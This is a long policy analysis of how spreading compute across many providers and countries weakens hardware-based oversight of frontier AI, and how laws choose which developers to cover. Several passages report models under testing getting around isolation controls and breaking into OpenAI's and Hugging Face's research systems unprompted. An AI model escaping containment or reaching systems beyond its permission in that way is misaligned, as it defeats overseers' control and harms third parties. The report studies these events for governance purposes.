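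Older chips without the mechanism would remain in use, but their share of capacity might shrink quickly. If world capacity continued to grow 3.3-fold a year and every new chip had the mechanism, older chips would make up about 9% of capacity after two years and less than 1% after four. A bigger problem is that the mechanism depends on a few manufacturers. If new companies in other countries learn to make good chips before the mechanism is ready, buyers can choose chips without it. The paper warns that the mechanism would take about as long to develop as manufacturing may stay concentrated.

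Governments might also refuse to buy chips that another country can switch off. Requiring several governments to agree to any shutdown would reduce this fear, but nobody has designed such a system in detail, and every additional country with a large stock of chips would have to accept it.

Another hardware proposal would limit how fast chips can exchange data outside small approved groups, to stop developers from assembling large clusters. Distributed training undermines this proposal most directly, because the limit is much less useful when training needs less communication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the version built into chips as speculative.

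### Cutting off supply

A compute provider can suspend a customer's account immediately, without any new technology. This works only for rented machines and only until the customer finds another provider.

When one developer trains across many sites, shutting down a single site may no longer stop the run. Google designed Decoupled DiLoCo to keep training when groups of chips fail, and the software would respond in much the same way if the authorities disconnected a site. But a single company still controls the run, so a government with authority over that company can order it to stop training at every site.

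Kryś and colleagues are more concerned about decentralised training. In a peer-to-peer network, the machines would assign tasks and check results among themselves, and would reorganise when some of them left, with no company in charge and no single machine essential. They contrast this with open-weight models, which need specialised clusters to run on a large scale, so the authorities can still intervene at those clusters.

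No training run has been that independent, and decentralised runs are still about a thousand times smaller than frontier ones. For now, the realistic worry is a model well below the frontier that nobody can switch off.

In the table below, "many sites" means one owner with chips in many places, "many owners" means hundreds of firms with large holdings, and "open rental" means almost anyone can rent a large amount of compute.

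| Control | What it assumes | With many sites | With many owners | With open rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Few plants make advanced chips | Little changes | More buyers to vet and more possible resellers | Little effect without rules on use |
| November 2026 remote-access rule | Operators need chips under American control | Mostly intact, since linked sites count together | More operators to check | Works if suppliers and operators know who the users are |
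| Chip registers | Few plants, honest reports of transfers | Intact, with more places to inspect | Usable, with much more to record | Show who holds a chip but not who uses it |
| Cluster registers | Large runs need large clusters | Weaker, as each site may be smaller | Sites visible, but links between them unclear | Show the site but not the customer |
| Identity checks | Few providers, rented chips | Intact if one provider runs the sites | Weak unless providers share information | Useful, but no help with chips that developers own |
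| Workload monitoring | A provider sees most of the run | Mostly intact within one provider | Less accurate, with more false alarms | Shows the kind of work but little about the model |
| Location checks on chips | Few chip designers | Intact | Intact for chips that have them | No help against remote use |
| On-chip metering and off-switches | Few designers and plants | Intact if someone builds them | Intact on new chips, if governments accept them | Could limit use, but not yet available |
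| Cutting off supply | Few providers or sellers | One site may not be enough, but an order to the owner is | Weak unless many owners act together | Quick, until the customer finds another provider |

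## Does spreading compute leave a gap in the oversight of model development?

Weaker hardware controls would matter little if overseers had another way to do the same work. The worry is that they have none. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. To oversee frontier development, a government must identify the developers, observe their work, verify what they say about it and be able to stop it.
2. Hardware now provides part of each function, because a few companies own most of the chips and know who uses them.
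3. If ownership spreads to hundreds of companies in dozens of countries, that contribution disappears.
4. Nothing else replaces it.
5. So a gap opens in the oversight of development, even if there are no more frontier developers than before.

Spreading chips would make it much harder to stop a developer that can't or won't obey. But some of the gap in oversight already exists, because chip owners' records have never contained most of what an overseer would want to know about a model.

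If frontier AI belongs with nuclear power and drugs, as most proposals for overseeing it assume, then an overseer needs all four functions before anything reaches the market. Courts deal with many dangerous products by making the seller pay afterwards, but that works badly where a single accident could be very large. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that American regulators are involved much earlier in both industries. Nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial plans and results before and during testing.

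### A company with twelve providers

Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about two thirds of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and uses the model only for its own research. It divides the training run equally among twelve compute providers in five countries, so each supplies 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With H100s at half their peak speed, the run would occupy about 140,000 chips for 100 days, or a little under 12,000 at each provider.

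Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter article written soon after OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared in 2024, points out that developers can use a compute threshold for identity checks to work out exactly how to avoid them. If all five countries required checks only on customers who buy 10²⁶ FLOP from one provider, none of the twelve providers would have to check this company's identity.

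The plan would be hard to carry out. Hyperdimensional left open whether a run could be divided between data centres with different owners. INTELLECT-1 has since been trained that way, but it is a small model. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the penalty for training separate copies, twelve copies would also need about 1.6 times as much compute as one. A company would need a strong reason to hide before it used that much extra compute.

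### What the hardware contributes

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, summarises a proposal by Lennart Heim and others under which compute providers would act as "securers, record-keepers, verifiers, and enforcers" for governments. For the company above, their contribution would depend on how many of them there were:

| Function | One provider in one country | Twelve providers in five countries |
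|---|---|---|
| Identify | The provider knows its largest customer | Each provider knows a customer below the threshold |
| Observe | It sees all the chip-hours and can often recognise training | Each sees a twelfth of the chip-hours |
| Verify | Its bill gives a total to compare with the developer's figure | The total appears only if someone adds up twelve bills |
| Stop | It can cut off the whole run | Each can cut off a twelfth |

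The middle column describes what a government could get from a provider, which is more than governments now collect. The 2023 reporting order has been revoked, and the remote-access rule is aimed at China and other embargoed countries. An American developer's provider therefore mostly knows who its customer is and has no duty to tell anyone. The claim that hardware "now" provides part of each function somewhat overstates current oversight. Spreading compute would mainly remove oversight that governments could have built, rather than oversight they already use.

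Some of the lost oversight could also be restored if providers had to report every customer above 10²⁵ FLOP to one public body, which added up the reports. The company's total would pass 10²⁶ as soon as three of its twelve providers reported, since 3 × 5 × 10²⁵ = 1.5 × 10²⁶. The scheme could therefore work even if several of the five countries stayed out. But if the company bought its compute through twelve subsidiaries with nothing in common on paper, the public body wouldn't know which reports to add together, so providers would also have to trace who owned each customer.

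### Could the law treat developers like banks?

The best reply to the argument is that regulators can identify a handful of famous companies without tracking their hardware. A bank needs a licence, examiners can demand its books, and the supervisor can restrict its business, and none of these powers depends on tracking the bank's computers. If only five or six organisations build frontier models, legislators can impose duties on them based on the kind of organisation they are or how much they spend, wherever their chips are.

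This reply succeeds on identification for the developers that matter most today. According to Kwon and Casper, New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. They file it with an office of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, and must renew it every two years.

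If the company using twelve providers is OpenAI or Google, everyone already knows that it builds frontier models. An unknown company is harder to identify, and its spending is a good sign of frontier development only while such development is expensive. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, its training run would cost about $670 million, and investors, suppliers and tax authorities tend to notice sums of that size. If compute became cheap, as this scenario assumes, and the price fell to a tenth of that, the run would cost $67 million, which plenty of firms spend on ordinary computing.

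Kwon and Casper also identify a circular problem. To show that the law covers a company, a regulator may need to know how much compute the company has used or what its models can do. But the regulator can demand those facts only from a company it already knows is covered. A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy ask developers for code, training data and model parameters. Kwon and Casper think a company could ignore its duties under that bill for years undetected, unless it released a model or an employee spoke up. A duty to register puts the burden on the company to come forward, but a register of developers doesn't show which models each developer has or what it does with them.

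### Work that stays inside the company

The question is most pressing for internal deployment, a developer's use of a model within the company. Kwon and Casper distinguish this from development, when people are still building the system. An internally deployed model does useful work, often with fewer safeguards than a model released to customers would have. Some employees use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code and start training runs.

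OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on this use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November, estimates how often its agents finished research tasks that researchers had handed to them, without any human stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results by the time a person would need:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
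|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The Rundown AI adds that the mix of tasks changed over the period, so any rise in success may partly reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

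Researchers also delegated more work. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* report of 6 September. People still set the priorities and supplied many of the ideas. Researchers credited humans with the ideas in OpenAI's sample from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

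This kind of use already appears to affect the pace of development. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. That share is much less certain than the speed-up, because there was no version of the company without AI to compare against.

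Harm can also come from a model that no customer has used. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. This was testing rather than internal deployment, but a rule that applies only from public release would not have covered it in either case.

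### Why release is the wrong starting point

The twelve-provider company never releases its model, so duties that begin at release never apply to it. Under both the RAISE Act and SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, a developer owes the public a report on a model only when it "deploys" the model by making it available to someone else. The federal bill would forbid the deployment of models that break its rules, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the company could use its model indefinitely without breaching that ban.

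Lawmakers in both states saw some of the problem. Kwon and Casper note that both laws require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and to send regulators a confidential summary every quarter. Developers must also review their assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, but neither law explains how much use counts as "extensive". Kwon and Casper think the EU's AI Act covers most internal use, since it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use. But they expect regulators to receive mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures, because the detailed report on a model is due when it goes on the market.

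Unlike internal use, release also gives a regulator a fixed version of the model to examine on a known date. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it and gives it new tools throughout February. By March the system may be able to do far more, but the company decides which changes are material, so it may owe no new disclosure if it has judged each one too small to count.

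A rule could apply earlier, during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A law like this would cover the twelve-provider company even if it never meant to release anything.

### What chip totals miss

An episode at OpenAI in August 2026 suggests that concentrating chips would not have closed this part of the gap. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company had early evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research systems. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class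 models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%.

The increase made up for about 85% of the fall. Together, those percentages imply that the total for the work OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%. Anyone watching that total would have seen almost no change, even though OpenAI had found a possible danger that week and restricted its most advanced model because of it. This would be true even if only a few companies owned the chips.

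Chip data can be more informative when a developer stops a whole kind of work. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, and compute for reinforcement learning dropped sharply. A provider that could see that work could have helped confirm the stoppage, though it might have seen little if OpenAI had used the chips for other work.

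Training compute also doesn't measure capability that a developer adds later. Ansari describes how a model can do better on hard problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts, and suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design might need only 10²⁴ in another that uses more compute on each answer. Developers can also build on existing models. The twelve-provider company could do both, and its providers would then see only scattered, modest jobs. Observing its work would fail, but it would also fail if the company used one provider, because there is no legal right to look inside the company.

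### Checking the developer's account

Even if a law gives regulators that right and the company has to describe its models, regulators still need a way to check whether the description is true. Under the two state laws, they get summaries without the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper find nothing in either law that would let regulators check the summaries independently. Outsiders can test public models, as METR does in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, but they cannot test a model that stays inside the company.

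An outside examiner with access can improve oversight. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic added in the private version of its report, which METR read, that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use in mid-July were low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

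Even so, METR depended on Anthropic for its evidence and for permission to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. That may well be a good reason, but it leaves the public unable to check the finding. A dishonest developer could also show an examiner only selected records.

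Chip records help the regulator check a company's claims because they come from its compute providers, not the company itself. Suppose the twelve-provider company reports that it used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below a legal threshold of 10²⁶. If it had one provider, a single bill for 6 × 10²⁶ would show that the report was false. With twelve, each provider's record of 5 × 10²⁵ is consistent with the report, but any two records add up to more than the company reported. Spreading compute therefore makes the amount of training harder to verify, though sharing records would largely fix this. Even a full set of bills would not show whether the model can break into other companies' systems or whether it is now designing its successor. To check those claims, the regulator needs evidence from inside the company, which only the law can secure.

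### Stopping work without the developer's help

The developer also controls the means of stopping a model quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, but OpenAI makes that decision. The company has promised to slow or stop development that it can't make safe, and after the Hugging Face incident it suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules as well as a voluntary slowdown.

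A legal order would usually be enough. A developer with offices, bank accounts and thousands of employees in a country has a lot to lose by defying its courts, and if it obeys, it can stop the run at all twelve providers itself. The comparison with banks works well in that case. It fails if the company's home government supports the company, or if the order comes from a country where the company has little to lose. An order also doesn't help if the developer has lost control of its own systems. That possibility is not just theoretical, because the models that reached Hugging Face got past controls that OpenAI had meant to work.

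In those cases, somebody has to cut off the company's access to the chips. One government can order this if there is only one provider, but with twelve providers in five countries, shutting down eleven may not be enough. If one copy of the finished model runs on 48 chips, the last provider's 11,700 chips could run about 240 copies. Detection requires far fewer providers to cooperate, since reports from three of the twelve would reveal a run above the threshold. Stopping the work against the company's will requires all twelve to act, so one unwilling government can keep it going. Better domestic law can't solve that problem, because the problem comes from the chips being spread across countries.

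## How can the law decide which developers to oversee?

A law that puts duties on frontier developers needs a criterion for deciding which organisations it covers. Legislators can base this on the compute used to train a model, the company's revenue, its research spending, or what the model can do in testing. According to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, laws most often define frontier models by training compute.

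### The definitions in four laws

The EU AI Act's *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can try to show that a model above this threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it.

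California's SB 53 covers two tiers of developer, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the definitions. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and has used or intends to use more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations to do so. A "large frontier developer", which has stricter duties, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The model must be a foundation model, which the law defines, according to the legal database Counsel Stack, as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A program that only predicts protein shapes would therefore fall outside the law at any size.

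New York amended its RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 and adopted California's definition almost word for word (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

| Law | Training compute above | Compute that counts | Stricter tier | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
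| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | All computation used for training, including synthetic data and fine-tuning | None based on revenue | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Revenue above $500 million | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Same as California | January 2027 |
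| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Same as California | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

New York's legislature first sought to define large developers by compute costs above $100 million, because most AI developers did not yet have significant revenue, as Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains. The original act also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. The March amendment dropped both provisions.

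### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for a compute threshold. A developer can estimate the compute for a run before it begins, so legal duties can start before the model exists. Compute providers can check the figure without seeing the model. A developer that uses less compute to escape the law will generally produce a weaker, and so less risky, model. The threshold also spares small organisations, since Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million in 2024.

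Heim and Koessler treat compute as only a rough indicator of danger. More compute usually lowers a model's loss, lower loss usually brings more capability, and more capability usually brings more risk, but each of these relationships is imperfect. If each had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 (0.8³). Heim and Koessler therefore want a compute threshold to be used only to identify which developers must notify the government and examine their models closely. The findings should then determine which safeguards each developer needs. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant's concentration is above a set level before they order a full risk assessment.

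Tested capability makes a poor first filter, even though it is closer to what a regulator cares about. Nobody can test a model before training it, and good tests are expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that a law triggered by dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. That would be especially harmful now, because the public gets most of its knowledge of these capabilities from the developers.

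### Why a fixed number ages

When Heim and Koessler wrote, no developer had officially reported a training run above the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which they described as aimed at models beyond the frontier. The largest known run, for GPT-6 Astra, has since used an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about nine times the American threshold and about a hundred times the European threshold of 10²⁵.

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the European threshold within months. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation and made a review one of its priorities for 2026, but by April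 it had not committed to a change. California's Department of Technology, by contrast, can only recommend changes to the legislature, though it must review the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. An earlier draft of the law let the attorney general adjust the definitions, but legislators removed that power, according to a California Assembly analysis.

It isn't obvious whether the compute threshold should rise or fall. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because they let more companies reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 4.6 × 10²⁴ in three years, less than half the European threshold. One alternative is a threshold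 that moves with the frontier, such as a tenth of the largest known run. Today that would be 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost the same as the American threshold. This would keep the list of covered models short, but older models would drop off the list as the frontier advanced, even though they had not become safer.

Whether a law covers a model can depend on where the law sets its compute threshold. The main training phase of DeepSeek's V4-Pro used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just 3% below the European threshold, and the specialist training that followed probably pushed the total above it. The total is still only about a tenth of the American threshold, so none of the three state laws covers the model.

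Reinforcement learning has further weakened the case for compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the first, largest phase of training, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more compute and developers repeated it many times for the same model. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan cited industry estimates of 10 to 20% for everything after that phase, and expected the share to rise. The states now appear to have been right to count reinforcement learning.

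Training compute also leaves out the extra compute a model uses when it reasons for longer. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024, beat many frontier models at programming, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. They also ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

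Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after the main training phase can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute. They suggest that regulators could set the compute threshold about ten times lower to leave a margin for these improvements. This would cover more of the models that improve later, along with many that never become dangerous.

### Adding up a whole project

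What counts as "training compute" is open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the extra compute counts when a developer uses one model to write training data for another or restarts a failed run from a saved copy. They also ask what happens if a model keeps learning after release. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) discusses other ways around a threshold, including distillation and enlarging an existing model.

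*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting everything a developer spends on developing a model, including abandoned versions and any "teacher" model whose outputs are used for distillation. The paper gives the example of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million for the model, but that figure left out the cost of R1, the stronger model that served as its teacher.

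The choice of method can decide whether the law applies. Take a developer that uses compute as follows:

| Activity | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Main training run | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Generating synthetic data | 0.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Training a teacher model | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Abandoned versions | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

Heim and Koessler's method gives 7 × 10²⁵. Adding reinforcement learning, under a narrow reading of the state laws, brings the total to 9 × 10²⁵, and adding synthetic data, as the EU does, brings it to 9.5 × 10²⁵. Only the total for the whole project, 1.4 × 10²⁶, exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends not counting abandoned versions, which would help developers near a threshold stay below it.

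Casper and colleagues would exempt the compute behind open models and data that developers obtain for free, since its origin is often impossible to trace. But if a developer released such a model itself within, say, the previous six months, regulators may want to count that compute. Otherwise the developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again and restart its compute count from zero. Work done only to reduce risks to society is also exempt, so that a company never has to choose between a safety measure and staying below the threshold. The developer would list every item and justify each exemption in a report that others can audit.

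These rules settle most of the disputes about synthetic data, failed runs and teacher models. They don't help with long running times or better algorithms, because in those cases the developer really has used less training compute. They also make compute a less convenient filter. A provider's bill shows how many chip-hours a customer used but not which project they were for, and nobody knows in advance how many versions a developer will abandon. California's review must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify. Counting a whole project's compute is worse on all three criteria than counting a single run's. A regulator could avoid dividing compute between projects by counting everything a company uses, but then the trigger would be based on the company instead of a model.

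### Triggers based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for what they call entity-based regulation, and offer sample wording for a trigger based on spending. The law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing AI with broad, human-like abilities in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The amount is illustrative, and legislators could count spending on compute alone.

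Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies, because so much of the risk comes from what the company does around its models. Once a drug has left the factory, the company can do little to make it more dangerous, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank.

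Some of that risk comes from the developer itself rather than from any feature of its models. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm badly and let a foreign government steal it. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body that was meant to prevent both. Other risks come from combinations of models. For example, a company might have a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Testing each model alone could miss what the two can do together.

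With a company trigger, the law also doesn't have to define when a retrained model counts as a new one. If the duty belongs to the company, it can report at regular intervals on everything it is training or using.

Legislators could get many of these benefits by using a compute threshold to identify developers and then imposing duties on the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a sensible intermediate step. California's SB 53, enacted two months after their paper, comes close to it. The law identifies developers by the compute used to train their models, but it also requires large developers to describe their internal governance and security. The remaining disagreement is mainly about which developers the law covers.

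### New entrants, imitators and affiliates

A revenue trigger takes the longest to cover a new company. A company might start in January 2027 with $2 billion from investors, spend $1.5 billion that year and train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but sell nothing until 2028, when it earns $600 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover it from the start, because it plans to spend more than $1 billion (though a regulator would have to learn of the plan). The states' compute threshold would apply once training began. The company would not meet the revenue test for a large frontier developer until January 2029. A supermarket chain that trained the same model would count as large immediately, because the revenue doesn't have to come from AI.

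Developers that imitate a leading model can escape all three financial and compute triggers. A small firm could pay $3 million for the leading model's answers, train its own model on them and stay far below every threshold. New York's original rule on distillation would not have covered the firm either, because of the $5 million minimum. A capability test could cover the firm's model, and in Europe the Commission could designate the model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but someone would first have to notice the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would be insufficient if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

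Modified open-weight models raise a similar problem. In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used more than 10²⁶ operations, so their laws do not cover a company that makes small changes to someone else's frontier model. The Illinois definition is less explicit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) deleted a passage explaining when an unaffiliated company that modifies a model becomes a frontier developer, and the final law does not replace it.

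A company could also stay under the threshold by splitting itself up. If four subsidiaries each spend $300 million on research, none reaches $1 billion, although together they spend $1.2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording does not mention affiliates. They rely on legal doctrines that let courts and regulators treat related companies as one, and argue that so few companies are at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. That is plausible for today's developers, but less so if compute is cheap enough that hundreds of companies could be hiding a large training run.

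The state laws add up affiliates' revenue, but their definitions don't add up affiliates' compute. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and passes it to another, which adds 6 × 10²⁵ more. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, but neither company has used 10²⁶ itself. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* cover this case because both define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". California's list of definitions has no entry for "person", so the outcome there is harder to predict. A short clause that adds together affiliates' compute and spending would fix these problems.

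### Four invented developers

The differences between the triggers are easier to see with four invented developers:

- **A large laboratory** earns $20 billion a year, spends $15 billion on research and has trained a model with 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
- **A start-up** earns $10 million, spends $600 million on research and has trained one model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
- **A big spender** earns $5 billion, spends $3 billion on research and has trained 40 separate models with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP each.
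- **A volunteer collective** has 10,000 contributors, no revenue and no budget. It has trained one model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 250 times as much as Covenant-72B.

| Trigger | Large laboratory | Start-up | Big spender | Volunteer collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes, for each model | Yes, but it may be unclear who is responsible |
| States, basic tier: 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | No | Probably in New York and Illinois, unclear in California |
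| States, stricter tier: 10²⁶ and $500 million revenue | Yes | No | No | No |
| $500 million revenue alone | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| $1 billion research spending | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 10²⁶ for a whole project | Yes | Yes | Only if several models count as one project | Yes |
| Capability close to the best models | Yes | Probably | Not individually, perhaps together | Probably not |

The European threshold covers all four, but only because it is low enough to cover many other models. The states' stricter tier covers only the large laboratory. The start-up avoids those duties, though it could probably afford a safety report. Its model's final run alone would cost about $225 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour and half of the H100's peak speed.

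The big spender used 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in total on its 40 models, more than GPT-6 Astra used, but it isn't a frontier developer under any of the state laws.

The collective's model is probably less capable than its training compute suggests. If Epoch AI's extrapolation is right and training 10,000 separate copies takes six times as much compute as ordinary training to reach the same quality, the model would be about as good as one trained in the ordinary way with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The law also has to identify someone to hold responsible. A regulator could start with the organisers, who in real projects have designed the system and chosen which contributions to accept. The problem is remote for now, since Covenant-72B used about 1/20 of the compute that would meet the European threshold and 1/200 of the compute that would meet the American one.

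A law that applied above either 10²⁶ FLOP or $1 billion in research spending would cover the laboratory, the start-up and the big spender. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute because a developer can lower one by raising the other. Paying people to write training data, for example, costs a lot of money but uses no compute. New York's original definition of a frontier model was easier to avoid because it required a developer to exceed both a compute and a cost threshold.

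Of the designs compared here, the either-or trigger seems best, if it counts affiliates and a regulator can add developers whose models turn out to be dangerous. It would cover some companies that pose little risk, but the law could let them prove it, as the EU does.

### What changes when the chips spread

None of these triggers depends on who owns the chips. A run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP counts the same whether it uses one data centre or is spread across twelve compute providers. Ownership matters only when a regulator wants to check the developer's compute figure against the providers' records.

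Spending is easier to check, since it appears in the company's accounts wherever the chips are. But if compute became much cheaper, a company could do far more research before its spending reached $1 billion. A spending trigger also needs a rule for compute that the developer didn't pay for that year, such as chips it bought earlier or time on a government's supercomputer.

Revenue is the criterion least related to either chips or AI. A regulator can also test a model's capabilities regardless of where the chips are, as long as it knows the model exists and can get access to it.

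Location can still decide whether a state's law applies. New York's act covers a frontier model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in the state. Running a model in a single data centre in Buffalo might be enough to bring it under the act. The act would not apply to a developer with no staff, chips or customers in New York, however large its model was.

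## How can overseers see what happens inside a developer?

Once a law covers a developer, the regulator has to find out what the company is building and how the company uses it. The regulator's methods range from reading what the developer publishes to stationing an examiner in the developer's offices. The most important difference between these methods is who chooses the evidence, because a developer that picks what outsiders see can mislead them without saying anything false.

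| Tool | Before training | During training | In internal use | At release | Who controls the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks and reports | Planned tests and safeguards | Very little | Very little in public, a summary for regulators | The developer's account of its tests | The developer |
| Incident reports | Nothing | Failures that the developer notices | Failures that the developer notices | Harm or misuse that the developer learns of | The developer, until it reports |
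| Whistleblowers | Plans that staff know about | Whatever staff see | Whatever staff see | Warnings that managers ignored | Individual employees |
| Demands for documents | Plans, if the regulator knows to ask | Logs and test results | Internal assessments | The full technical file | The developer holds it, and the law can compel it |
| Outside audits | Whether procedures exist | Mostly past records | A sample of past records | Whether the developer kept its promises | The developer, within the auditor's contract |
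| Government tests | Nothing, as there is no model | Saved copies, with access | The internal model, with access | What the finished model can do | The tester, but the developer supplies the model |
| Embedded evaluators | Plans and compute bookings | Results as they appear | What the model may do, and what it did | Whether earlier warnings led to changes | Shared, depending on rights of access |

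### What developers publish

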